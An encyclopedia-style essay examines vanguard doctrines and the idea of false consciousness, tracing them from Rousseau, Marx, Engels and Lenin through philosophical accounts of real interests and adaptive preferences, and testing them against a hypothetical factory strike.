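# Claims to know the people's true interests: vanguard doctrines, false consciousness and their record

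## Where the claim came from and how the argument runs

A vanguard, in politics, is an organised minority that claims to understand a group's interests better than the group does, and to lead it for that reason. Vanguard doctrines are the theories that defend such a claim. The best known belongs to the Marxist tradition, where the group is the working class and the vanguard is a revolutionary party. There are also vanguard doctrines outside Marxism. The Egyptian Islamist Sayyid Qutb, for example, called for a vanguard of believers to restore Islamic society. These doctrines are distinctive because they allow the vanguard, when it disagrees with most people about what they should have, to set aside what they say they want and go by what is supposedly in their interest.

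The *expressed will* of a group is what its members say they want, whether by voting, striking, petitioning or answering questions. Their *true interests* (many writers say "real interests") are what would be good for them, or what they would want under better conditions, whether or not they want it now. *Ideology*, in the critical sense used here, means widely held attitudes that are mistaken or misleading and that help to keep a bad social order in place. *False consciousness* is the state of people who misjudge their situation or their interests because ideology has distorted their beliefs or wants.

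The doctrine gained practical importance when parties that held it took power, first in Russia in 1917. The ideas behind it are much older, and several of the writers who developed them would have rejected its conclusion.

### Rousseau's general will

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), asked how people could live under common laws and still obey only themselves. He answered that the citizens together should be sovereign, with the final power to make law, and that the *general will* should direct them. The general will aims at the common interest, while the *will of all* is the sum of what each person wants for himself. Rousseau held that the general will is what remains of everyone's private wills once the pluses and minuses among them cancel out. For example, if every household in a village wants the new road to run past its own door, the wishes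 about the route cancel out and the wish for a road remains.

A people can therefore vote for something other than what it wills in this deeper sense. Rousseau wrote that the people is never corrupted but is "often deceived". He called the voters a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it, and concluded that they needed a legislator, a wise outsider who would draft their institutions. Ideally, the legislator would be a superior intelligence that saw all the human passions without feeling any of them.

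Rousseau put two obstacles in the way of a vanguard that wanted to use this. First, his legislator drafts laws but has no right to enact them. A draft becomes law only when the people freely vote for it, because until then nobody can be sure that one man's will agrees with the general will. Second, citizens should deliberate with adequate information and without forming factions. If one faction grows large enough to prevail over all the rest, there is no longer a general will, and the opinion that wins is only a private one. On that reasoning, a ruling party could hardly interpret the general will, since its dominance would destroy that will.

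The requirement of a vote is weaker than it looks. Rousseau conceded that the legislator could neither make ordinary people understand his reasons nor use force on them, so he looked favorably on lawgivers who had credited their own wisdom to the gods. People who vote for a constitution because they think it came from the gods have consented to it only weakly.

Scholars still disagree about whether Rousseau's general will is simply whatever a properly conducted assembly decides or a standard of justice and common good that an assembly may fail to meet. A vanguard needs the second reading, because on the first there is nothing for it to know until the assembly votes. Even on the second, Rousseau described no procedure for checking the assembly's decision against the standard and correcting it.

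The most notorious phrase in the book concerns the citizen who refuses to obey the general will. Rousseau wrote that the whole body shall compel him, which means that "he will be forced to be free". He had in mind a sort of free rider, who regards his contribution to the community as a gift he need not make and wants the rights of a citizen without the duties. In the same sentence, Rousseau justifies the compulsion on the ground that giving each citizen to his country secures him against all personal dependence. Nobody is at the mercy of a master if everyone is subject to a law that everyone made. The encyclopedia entry *General Will* points out that readers who find authoritarianism in the phrase have tended to pass over the clause about dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* describes his political aim as a community of free and equal citizens who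 are themselves sovereign.

So the passage allows a people to enforce its laws on a member, but doesn't allow a few members to impose their wisdom on the people. Still, anyone could borrow its wording to describe coercion as liberation, on the grounds that it serves a will the person is said to have already. Robespierre and other leaders of the French Revolution studied Rousseau closely, and revolutionaries of the next century studied those leaders.

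### Marx and Engels on workers who free themselves

Rousseau did not explain why people would be deceived in the same direction, year after year. Karl Marx offered an explanation in *The German Ideology*, a set of manuscripts he wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1845 and 1846. Its best-known sentence is "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." A class that controls material production also controls what the manuscript calls the means of mental production, which in practice would include printing presses, schools and pulpits. The ideas of those who lack such means are, "generally speaking", subject to that class. Marx's example is a country where the king, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) are competing for power. There, the separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine and passes for an eternal law.

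The surrounding pages fit badly with a vanguard doctrine, even though this passage seems to support one. Marx was attacking German philosophers who thought they could liberate people by correcting their ideas. For the mass of workers, he wrote, the philosophers' notions "do not exist" and so do not need dissolving, and circumstances had long since dissolved whatever religion the workers once had. That was surely too optimistic about European workers in the 1840s, but it shows that he was not describing a deluded mass in need of teachers. He also observed that every class trying to replace a ruling class has to present its own interest as the common interest of all society. At first the claim is partly true, because the rising class shares enemies with everyone else under the rulers. Once it has won, its separate interest develops and the others turn against it. Marx meant the bourgeoisie,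 but his reasoning would also apply to a party that takes power in the workers' name.

Elsewhere Marx was less hopeful about what workers believed. In an 1870 letter to Sigfrid Meyer and August Vogt, he described English workers who misjudged their own interests by hating Irish workers as competitors, which strengthened their employers' hold over them. The ruling class, he wrote, kept this hatred alive through the press, the pulpit and the comic papers. The *Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Engels in 1848, had already claimed that communists had an advantage over the great mass of the proletariat (the class that lives by selling its labour) because they clearly understood where the movement was heading. That claim can be read as the beginning of a vanguard doctrine.

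The two men were explicit, however, about who should do the liberating. Marx drafted the rules of the International Workingmen's Association, or First International, a federation of workers' societies from several countries. Its *General Rules, October 1864* open with the statement that the emancipation of the working classes "must be conquered by the working classes themselves". In keeping with this principle, delegates from the branches met each year in a congress, which proclaimed the common aspirations of the working class, elected a General Council of workingmen and heard the Council's public account of its work. When the International issued new rules in 1871, it kept the opening sentence.

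Fifteen years after the founding, Marx and Engels threatened to break with the German party over the same principle. Bismarck's Anti-Socialist Law had driven the party's press abroad, and a committee of three in Zurich was to supervise a new paper. The editors of Engels's *Letter to Karl Marx, September 9, 1879* identify the three as Karl Höchberg, Eduard Bernstein and Carl August Schramm. They had published an anonymous article on the movement's future, which recommended giving seats in parliament to men who had had the time and opportunity to master the material, since a simple working man seldom had the leisure. Marx and Engels replied in *Circular Letter to August Bebel, Wilhelm Liebknecht, Wilhelm Bracke and Others*. They quoted the International's principle and refused to co-operate with men who said that the workers were "too uneducated to emancipate themselves" and must wait for benevolent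 people from the upper and middle classes to free them.

That was a harsh paraphrase. In the passages Marx and Engels quoted, the article talks about leisure and does not call workers incapable. Their letter also welcomed recruits from the ruling class who brought real knowledge with them, on condition that they "unreservedly adopt the proletarian outlook". Those who did not should have no say in the leadership. Somebody has to decide which outlook is proletarian, and in 1879 that was Marx, a doctor of philosophy, and Engels, a retired textile manufacturer. A later party could keep the rule about self-emancipation and still decide for itself who counted as thinking like a worker.

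In 1971, the American Marxist Hal Draper wrote that "proletarian revolution" can mean either that workers carry out their own liberation or that somebody uses them to carry out a revolution. He thought the second pattern was ancient and that Marx and Engels were the first socialists to be alert to the difference.

### The origin of "false consciousness"

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a private letter of 14 July 1893, written ten years after Marx's death. Marx never used the phrase, though many people assume that he explained the workers' failure to revolt by their false consciousness. Mehring, a German historian and socialist, had sent Engels his new book, and Engels replied with thanks and some self-criticism. He wrote that he and Marx had concentrated on showing that political and legal ideas derive from economic facts, and had neglected to explain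 how those ideas form in people's minds.

Engels wrote that ideology is a process that "the so-called thinker" carries out consciously, "but with a false consciousness". The thinker does not know the real motives that drive him, so he imagines others. He works with material inherited from earlier thinkers and takes it for the product of pure thought. Engels's examples are all intellectuals: Luther and Calvin overcoming Catholic doctrine, Hegel overcoming Kant, Rousseau overcoming Montesquieu. Each believes that he has won an argument, but Engels thought changed economic conditions did much to bring about the result. Engels joked that if Richard the Lionheart had introduced free trade, Europe would have been spared five centuries of misery.

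In Engels's letter, the person with the false consciousness is a theorist who mistakes the source of his own convictions, not a worker who votes for the wrong party. This makes the original concept more useful for examining a vanguard than for justifying one. The British philosopher Joseph McCarney (2005), in *Ideology and False Consciousness*, stressed how narrow the idea was. It referred to an individual's failure of self-awareness, and Engels used the phrase only once, in this private letter. Later writers have generally used it to mean a collective illusion of much wider scope. McCarney also argued that Marx did not regard ideology as false by definition. Marx's tone towards the ideologists he discussed was hostile, and on McCarney's account readers transferred that hostility to the concept.

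Theorists extended the idea of false consciousness to workers mainly from the 1920s on. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács took the decisive step in 1923, when he contrasted the thoughts workers actually had with those they would have if they fully grasped their situation. Antonio Gramsci in Italy and the philosophers of the Frankfurt School in Germany then tried to explain how whole populations come to accept an order that harms them. McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, likewise dated the main departures from the classical Marxist position on ideology to the years after Lukács's book and after the end of Lenin's active career. The Bolsheviks, Lenin's party, therefore took power without the theory of false consciousness in its familiar form. They had Lenin's argument, from a 1902 pamphlet, that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unionism.

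A timeline helps here, because the dates of writing and of printing are sometimes far apart:

- **1762.** Rousseau publishes *The Social Contract*.
- **1845–46.** Marx and Engels write *The German Ideology*. The part with the passage on ruling ideas first reaches print in 1924, in Russian, and in 1926 in German, according to Terrell Carver (2013), in *The German Ideology Never Took Place*.
- **1848.** The *Communist Manifesto* appears. It includes a one-sentence version of the thesis about ruling ideas.
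- **1864.** The First International adopts the rule on self-emancipation, and a London newspaper prints it within weeks.
- **1879.** Marx and Engels send their circular letter to the German party's leaders. The public first sees it in 1931.
- **1893.** Engels writes to Mehring. The Portuguese edition of the letter, *Carta a Franz Mehring*, gives 1898 for the first printing, in abridged form, in Mehring's history of German Social Democracy.
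- **1902.** Lenin publishes *What Is to Be Done?*
- **1917.** The tsar abdicates in March, and in November the Bolsheviks seize power.

So an ordinary socialist in 1917 could have read the rule of 1864, but not the letter that applied it against educated men who proposed to speak for workers.

### The argument in five steps

The following argument for a vanguard is pieced together from these texts, none of which lays it out in full.

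1. People can be mistaken about their interests.
2. Ideology causes such mistakes systematically.
3. Some group is free of the distortion.
4. That group can establish what the people would want without it.
5. It may therefore act against their expressed will.

Imagine that workers at an engine factory go on strike for a 10 percent raise and vote to return as soon as they get it. A revolutionary party then announces that the strikers really want a revolution.

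The party's argument begins with the modest claim that the strikers could be wrong about what higher pay will do for them. They think a tenth more will make their families secure, but rising rents or the next slump may cancel out the raise. Any of the strikers might accept this first step.

The second step gives a cause for the mistake. The party says that schools, newspapers and sermons have taught these men since childhood that there will always be masters and workers, so it does not occur to them to ask for more than a better wage. This is Marx's point about the means of mental production, and it explains why thousands of people would err in the same direction, when ordinary mistakes would vary. The claim needs evidence, since a man may ask for only a tenth more because newspapers have limited what he can imagine, or because his rent is due on Friday and he has seen what soldiers do to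 insurgents.

Step three moves from the strikers to the party. Its members have studied history and economics, and they say they have seen through the teaching that the strikers still accept. But they went to the same schools and read the same newspapers, so they need to explain how they escaped its influence. They might also have acquired a distorted view of their own, since people who have given their lives to a revolution have reasons to conclude that everybody wants one.

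Step four requires more than an accurate view of capitalism. A party might have no illusions about capitalism and still know very little about what these particular men care about, such as how they weigh a secure wage against a risky upheaval, or whether they would trust the people who proposed to run the works afterwards. To get from "they are misled" to "they would choose revolution", the party has to work out what the strikers would prefer if they were free of the ideology, which they are not yet.

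Step five permits the party to act for the workers without their consent. If the employer offers the full tenth, the party may block the settlement or launch an uprising in the strikers' name. If it already governs, it may treat the strike itself as an error and break it, on the ground that the workers really want a workers' government. Urging the strikers to refuse the offer, and leaving the decision to them, would be persuasion, which needs no theory of false consciousness to justify it.

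Steps one to four are factual claims about what people believe, why they believe it, who knows better and what people would otherwise choose. Step five is about what someone is permitted to do, and it follows from the other four only if we add the principle that whoever knows people's interests may enforce them. We do not generally accept that principle. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the surgeon knows that the patient needs the operation and is refusing only out of superstition. A defender of the vanguard has to show why politics is different, or why the stakes are high enough to override the refusal.

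People can stop at any step of the argument, and most do. A trade union organiser may accept the first two steps and respond by founding a newspaper. A socialist educator may also accept the third and conclude that the party should teach. Rousseau granted that the people is often deceived and even needs a wise adviser, but he required the adviser to submit every proposal to the people's free vote. Marx and Engels believed that ruling classes shape what workers think and that communists understood more than most, but in 1879 they still refused to work with anyone who proposed to emancipate the workers from above.

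## What it means to be mistaken about one's own interests

The argument for a vanguard begins with the claim that people can be mistaken about their interests. Few people would deny this, since most of us have badly wanted something and then regretted it. But philosophers disagree about what an interest is, and their answers determine what kinds of mistake are possible. A man who drinks from a polluted well because he thinks the water is clean has a false belief. It is harder to say what a servant has got wrong if she knows all the facts about her position and still likes it. A vanguard often deals with people who, like the servant, are not asking for what it offers.

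### Three accounts of interests

The main accounts differ over what makes it true that something is in a person's interest:

- On the *actual-want account*, something is in your interest if and only if you want it, or it helps you to get something you want.
- On the *idealised-want account*, something is in your interest if and only if you would want it for yourself after idealisation, which means replacing your actual wants with those you would have if you were better informed, more rational or more reflective.
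- On the *objective account*, some things are in your interest whether or not you want them, and whether or not you would want them after idealisation.

On the actual-want account, the strikers at the engine factory, who want a tenth more pay, can choose the wrong means to what they want. A striker who has overlooked the rising rents that will cancel out his raise is mistaken by his own present standards. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, repeats a well-known example of this from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is actually petrol. But the striker cannot be mistaken in what he wants for its own sake. If he cares most about a quiet life, then a quiet life is in his interest.

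The idealised-want account also allows for mistakes about ends. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She wants the marriage itself, but would not want it if she knew what it would be like. People can also fail to want things they would love, such as a fruit they have never tasted. A striker who has never had a say in running a factory might come to want a say more than money if he knew what having one was like.

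On the objective account, someone can know everything about her options, reason about them perfectly and still be wrong about her interests. If having a say over one's work is an objective good, a worker is worse off without it even if she would never care about it.

The phrase "true interests" covers both idealised wants and objective goods, so the two are easy to confuse. "The workers really want a revolution" is a claim about what they would want under better conditions. "A revolution would be good for the workers" may be a claim about objective goods, which could be true even if no amount of information would make them want one.

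### The traveller who craves milk

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave a careful version of the idealised-want account in his essay *Moral Realism* (1986). For any person, A, he imagines a second version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings and who reasons without error. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because A+ has different needs. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but A may need a great deal of it.

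In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon help, and exactly how unappealing Lonnie would find them. Knowing all this, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account they are what is good for Lonnie.

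For Railton, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, including his physical condition, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, not because Lonnie-Plus thinks they are. Lonnie-Plus reports those facts, much as an expert who gives a radioactive decay event a one in five chance reports the physics. Railton therefore called Lonnie's interest in the fluids "objective". The fluids are still not an objective good in the sense defined above, because their value depends on what Lonnie is like and what he would want if informed.

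Railton argued that such interests are real because they explain things. Suppose another traveller, Tad, has the same symptoms as Lonnie but happens to want clear fluids. Both do what they want, but Tad recovers sooner because his wants match his interests better. Interests can also explain why wants change. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then sees a sign for 7-Up and buys several bottles because the brand is familiar. He feels much better the next day. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, perhaps without learning why they work.

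Railton concluded that if people learn in this way, they will ordinarily be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are, other things being equal. He did not claim to have confirmed this, and he thought that this kind of learning often fails. People can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most basic interests, and their culture can pass on harmful wants as well as useful ones.

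### From the traveller to the strikers

Railton extended his account to politics. A society may neglect a group's interests while the group's upbringing keeps its members from wanting what they lack, so they feel no direct frustration. He expected the neglect to show up anyway, in low morale or alienation, and eventually in unrest if people had new experiences or stopped believing that nothing could change. His examples of groups that mobilised include the rebels against feudal estates and the movements for the vote and for collective bargaining.

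A striker who wants a 10% raise could be in Lonnie's position. The party says a fully informed version of him would want him to want a revolution.

Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus both want Lonnie to feel better and differ only about which drink will achieve it, so Lonnie is mistaken even on the actual-want account. The striker has several goals that may conflict. He may want to be secure, to end the foreman's bullying, and to see his children grow up. With a perfect knowledge of economics, he would know how likely a revolution is to bring each of these, but not how much risk to one he should accept for the sake of another. To settle that, we would have to know how he himself would weigh them once informed, and two strikers with the same information might weigh them differently.

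The evidence for a party's claim about a striker's interests is also much worse than the evidence for a doctor's advice to Lonnie. Doctors have treated dehydration many times and it works in nearly the same way in everyone, so a doctor can stand in for Lonnie-Plus. Lonnie can check the advice by the next morning and try another drink if the first doesn't help. Nobody can test a revolution overnight and then undo it. Its effects depend on what millions of other people do, including what the party does once it has won, and it may change the striker so much that his later approval or regret is little evidence of what was good for him beforehand.

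A further problem is that a revolution happens to everyone at once. Lonnie can have his soda and Tad can have water, but the strikers can't each have their own political system. Anyone who says a policy serves the workers' interests overall has to compare some workers' gains with others' losses. Railton admitted that for this his theory needs a "rather strong thesis" that fully informed people would mostly agree about whose interest matters more when two interests conflict.

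### Lukes on wants that power has shaped

So far, the striker might simply lack information. In *Power*, first published in 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) was concerned with people whose wants have been influenced by those who benefit from those wants. He distinguished three dimensions of power, which the factory can illustrate.

The employer exercises power in the first dimension by winning an open conflict, such as by refusing the raise and outlasting the strike. In the second dimension, he keeps an issue from coming up. He may get the union to agree to negotiate only about wages, so a worker who wants a share in running the factory has nowhere to raise it. The blog post *Lukes on power* (2010) traces this idea to the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that creating barriers to airing conflicts publicly is a form of power. In the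 third dimension, the worker doesn't want a share in running the factory, because those with power have shaped his beliefs and wants. He therefore has no grievance for the employer to defeat or keep off the agenda.

People can come to be mistaken about their own interests without anyone planning it. Dowding (2006), in *Three-Dimensional Power*, separates people who dominate others knowingly from those who do it without realising, and argues that the difference matters morally. An employer who sincerely tells his workers that they are incapable of management may have the same effect on them as one who says it cynically.

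Lukes held that one party has power over another when it affects the other against the other's interests. In the third dimension of power, he could not identify those interests by asking people what they want, since their answers might have been shaped by the power he was trying to detect. He therefore defined people's real interests as what they would choose under relative autonomy, and in particular independently of the power in question, for example through democratic participation. This version of the idealised-want account imagines people in better circumstances and expects their judgement to improve as a result.

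One of Lukes's main examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel was dominant, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that for years the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from arising, without the company doing much about it. Lukes inferred that Gary's residents had an interest in clean air, because people would rather not be poisoned, provided that pollution control need not put them out of work. Without that proviso, the inference is much less secure, because a steelworker who might lose his job has to weigh his health against his wages, and an observer can't tell from health statistics alone which he would choose.

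The absence of grievances is weak evidence that power has prevented them, since satisfied people have none either. To show that power was the cause, Lukes needed a comparison with people less exposed to it, such as the residents of East Chicago. In the chapters he added in 2005, he denied that there is a single canonical set of real interests that would settle every dispute.

Lukes's test is awkward for a vanguard because it leaves the choice to the people whose interests are at issue, once they are free of the power that shaped their wants. A party that removed the employer and took over the factory would also have power over the workers, and would control their newspapers and schools. If the workers then said they had wanted a revolution all along, Lukes would have the same reason to distrust their answer as he had under the employer.

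### Gilabert's case for an objective account

Lukes's approach gives no grounds for objecting if a person would choose subordination even when free of anyone's influence. Pablo Gilabert argues in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* that social critics should be able to say that such a person is missing something, and that they need an objective account of well-being to do so.

For Gilabert, to criticise an ideology is partly to say that it sustains a social order in which people are worse off than they could and should be, so the critic needs some idea of what it is to be better off. His main example is alienated labour, in which workers toil under bosses at repetitive tasks that stunt their talents, among people who are indifferent or hostile to them. Gilabert thinks this frustrates their interests in self-determination, personal development and mutual support, among other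 things. One idea that reconciles people to such work is that a job is only a source of income, and that freedom and fulfilment belong to the hours outside it. A striker who believes this will ask only for a tenth more pay. In Gilabert's view, the striker also has an interest in better work, even if he never feels the lack of it.

Gilabert's main argument draws on how people change their minds. Someone who comes to value friendship late in life will probably say that it would have been good for her all along, and give that as her reason for wanting it now. He concludes that we want such things because they are good, and that wanting them is not enough to make them good. He also warns that if it were enough, people could answer every criticism with "I am doing what I want" and solve any hardship by learning to like it. People often adapt their wants to what they can get, so this view would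 suit whoever caused the hardship.

These arguments work well against the actual-want account but less well against an account based on idealised wants. The woman who discovered friendship can say that it was good for her all along, in the sense that she would have wanted it if she had known what it was like. Gilabert considers two such tests from the philosopher Raymond Geuss: what people would want with perfect knowledge, and what they would want in conditions free of deprivation, coercion and misinformation. He replies that passing such a test may be good evidence that an interest is real but does not explain what makes it real.

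In practice, the two accounts give different answers only when someone would reject a supposed good with full knowledge of it. A recluse, for example, might have no use for friends however much he learned about friendship. Anyone who lists friendship as a good for all human beings has to say that he is mistaken. Gilabert's own version is less strict, since he ties a person's well-being to that individual's valuable features, but somebody still has to decide which features are valuable. One method he cites is to imagine two lives that are alike except that one contains more of the supposed good, and to ask which is better for the person living it. People from different traditions may answer differently, as the recluse presumably would.

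Gilabert acknowledges that it is easier to explain the difference between real and apparent interests than to say what anyone's real interests are. He proposes that people test their general principles against their judgements about particular cases, revise either when they conflict, and treat the considered agreement of everyone affected as the final test. This procedure gives a party no special standing, and he denies that an objective account of interests leads to authoritarian rule. But a party could adopt his account of what makes interests real without following his procedure for identifying them.

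### Why idealise, and by what procedure

The idealised-want account is meant to allow for serious mistakes about one's own interests while still deriving a person's good from that person's own wants. This compromise looks attractive, but over the last few decades philosophers have raised several doubts about whether the account can do both.

David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), asked why a theory that bases a person's good on her wants should look at any wants but her actual ones. In his analogy, as Sobel recounts it, it makes sense to change a watch's weak battery before checking the time, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to care about the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to correct a person's wants if they are a guide to some independent fact about what is good for her, but the idealised-want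 account is supposed to do without such a fact. Its defenders therefore seem to have to either accept actual wants, including the desire to drink the petrol, or admit that there are objective goods. Enoch made an exception for philosophers who offer the account as a reform of how we think about value, but Sobel points out that many of its leading defenders had offered it in that spirit.

Sobel's main reply is that what an option would be like is an independent fact, which a person can get right or wrong. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we would have her taste them all when she was equally hungry, clean her palate between samples, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste did not always count against the same flavour. We can design this test without a view about which flavour she ought to prefer. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants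 the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she had an accurate idea of the marriage and still wanted it, she would want the actual marriage.

This reply justifies little more than giving people an accurate picture of their options. It would entitle the party to work out what the strikers would want if they knew what life after a revolution would be like. But if a striker would stay attached to his church or his savings when fully informed, the party could not discard that attachment on the grounds that he got it from a bourgeois upbringing.

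Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could be fully informed. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates the difficulty with two lives, one of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Unlike tasting an ice cream, fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no settled personality from which to prefer one. Sobel had made a similar point, that someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

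Rosati also argued that even if such an adviser were possible, his advice might mean nothing to the person receiving it. If he were advising a tactless woman, for example, he would need empathy that she lacks to understand how she hurts her friends. He might then urge her to be kinder for reasons that don't matter to her.

Norlin thinks Rosati raises difficult problems for the ideal adviser but doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible. He notes that her objections apply to knowing all there is to know. Rosati might accept a standard based only on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That more modest standard seems reasonable, but a party that used it could no longer appeal to a perspective the striker was incapable of reaching.

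Even if idealisation is possible, it may not produce a single answer. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and cares intensely about the environment. An informed Greenie might be equally happy as a conservationist, a climate scientist or a banker investing in green technology. She might also find purpose and close friendships as an eco-terrorist. Some of these ideal selves would be horrified by one another. Horne's solution is that the actual Greenie is free to choose which of them has authority, but this leaves the decision to the person whose judgement the idealisation was meant to improve.

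The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was drawn to the idealised-want account, asked which procedure it should use to idealise a person's wants. A novel might contain no falsehoods but reliably turn altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before reading it and will regard it as an insight afterwards, so it is unclear whether becoming fully informed should include reading it. The order of a person's experiences might also affect what she ends up wanting. And a fully informed being would be so unlike any human that we might not be able to tell whether it had discovered something valuable or gone badly wrong.

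Each person could choose the procedure by which we idealise her, but Carlsmith objected that her present views about procedures may conflict, or may be as mistaken as her other views. Asking which procedure she would choose after idealisation is circular, because we would need a procedure to find that out. Requiring her to approve of the procedure once she has been through it does not help either, because successful brainwashing would pass that test. Graduates of a party school may be sincerely grateful for the education that made them communists, and seminary graduates may be just as grateful for theirs. The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* connects this debate with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for basing an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more.

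Carlsmith did not conclude that idealisation is useless. Different procedures might converge, or at least agree on a lot. For instance, very few of anyone's idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. A vague concept can also have clear cases, and Lonnie's milk is surely one.

### How much of the first step survives

People can be mistaken about how to get what they want, as all three accounts agree. If Marx was right that English workers strengthened their employers' hold over them by hating the Irish, those workers were mistaken by their own standards.

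People can also be mistaken about ends, but we can be confident of this only when the correction is small. Railton thought there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if a few of his beliefs changed. He suggested we might reach the fully informed self by adding such changes one at a time, provided their order doesn't affect the result. He called this condition "a big 'if'", and Carlsmith's cases are reasons to doubt it. A striker who spent a month on a works committee might well discover that he liked having a say. But there may be no definite answer to what he would want if most of his beliefs about society, religion and his own prospects were replaced, and the party's claim that he really wants a revolution depends on there being one.

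The party could turn to the objective account and say that a revolution would be good for the worker whatever he would want. It would then have to defend its list of goods to workers who might fully understand it and still reject it, and it could no longer claim to be carrying out their will.

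## False consciousness: definitions, causes and evidence

In 1832, the English radical William Benbow argued that no power could have reduced the people to their present state if they had understood their true interests. He said the ruling classes encouraged superstition and prejudice, which kept people from knowing their own worth and power. *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* (Roberts, 2024) traces the theory that false consciousness preserves domination back to this idea.

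The second step in the argument for a vanguard is the theory of false consciousness, which holds that ideology makes people systematically misjudge their interests. To establish it, a party has to show that people's beliefs are defective, that those beliefs help keep a bad social order in place, and that something about that order produces them. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

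### What makes a consciousness false

A belief is ordinarily called false if it does not match the facts, but theorists of ideology have used the word more loosely. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which appears in Eagleton's anthology *Ideology* (1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three senses in which a set of beliefs and attitudes might be called ideologically false.

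The critic may object to a belief's content. Geuss's examples include mistaking a social arrangement for a natural one, and one group's interest for everyone's. A subtler mistake is to overlook that acting on a belief has made it true. If managers think certain workers are lazy and so give them only dull work under close watch, the workers may well stop trying. The managers' belief is then true, but they are wrong to use it to justify the treatment that made it true.

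A critic may also object to a belief because its function is to support or justify oppressive institutions. A belief can do this and still be true. Geuss gives the example of people who think their rulers are so strong and ruthless that resistance is futile. Their belief helps the rulers stay in power, though it does not justify them. He asks why anyone should call a belief a delusion merely because of its effects, and suggests that the charge depends on whether people would give up the belief if they learned of those effects.

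The third objection concerns a belief's origin, since people may hold a belief for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is true. Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, imagines a society without astronomy whose members believe that the earth circles the sun, but only because the sun represents their king to them and the earth represents his subjects. Their belief is true, but they hold it for a bad reason. Philosophers usually warn against judging a belief by its origin, and Rosen agrees that a dubious motive never disproves a belief. But he thinks that when logic and evidence leave a question open, people should distrust an answer they believe only because it cheers them up.

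A vanguard needs to show the first kind of falsity, because it claims that people are wrong about their interests. Suppose the strikers at the engine factory ask for only a 10 percent raise because they expect soldiers to shoot anyone who asks for more. That expectation is very useful to their employer, but if it is correct, the party has identified a belief with an ideological function without showing that the strikers are mistaken.

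### Ignorance and resignation

People can be wrong about politically important matters without suffering from false consciousness. Rosen's example is public ignorance about the causes of BSE, or mad cow disease, in Britain. Even if a stingy government was to blame for the lack of research, the ignorance was not ideological, because it did not systematically help to sustain the social order.

*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) describes a low-paid Walmart employee who believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity and votes accordingly, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college and probably nobody will. He is a standard case of false consciousness because his error is about the social order and leads him to support it.

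Geuss describes people who think resistance is futile. They are resigned, but they may still see clearly that the social order is unjust and want it gone. If they have judged their rulers' strength correctly, a party that lectures them about exploitation is telling them what they already know. If they are too pessimistic, their false belief is about their chances of success rather than about what they want.

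### The fox, the grapes and the woman who starves herself

An *adaptive preference* is a want that has changed to fit what a person can get. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them and decides they are sour.

The fox's preference is adaptive only if he comes to rank the grapes lower because they are out of reach, so that he would no longer want them even if someone offered them to him. Enoch points out that several ordinary reactions look similar but are not adaptive in this sense. The fox may still think the grapes are sweet but eat something less appealing because he is hungry, in which case his ranking has not changed. Or he may learn that the climb is dangerous and decide that the grapes are not worth it, which is a sensible response to new information about the risk.

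By this standard, a striker who asks for 10 percent more pay because he expects to get nothing else has not adapted his preferences. He would have adapted them if he had once wanted a say in running the factory, saw that he would never have one, and persuaded himself that he wouldn't like it. His demand would be the same in either case, so the party cannot tell from it whether he has adapted his preferences.

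Enoch thinks there is usually something irrational about adaptive preferences. If someone offered you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to want that belief but no evidence that it was true. The fox in Aesop's fable is in a similar position. He has a reason to stop wanting the grapes he can't reach, since wanting them hurts, but he has learned nothing about how they taste. Still, adapting is often useful. A teenager who lacks the talent to compose great music may have a better life if she comes to prefer philosophy, and people living under oppression may need to adapt to cope.

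Enoch's main concern is whether such preferences are autonomous, meaning roughly that a person who acts on them is the author of her own life. His test case is a young woman in a highly conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can have more than they need. She chooses to do the same. This preference does not seem fully hers, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

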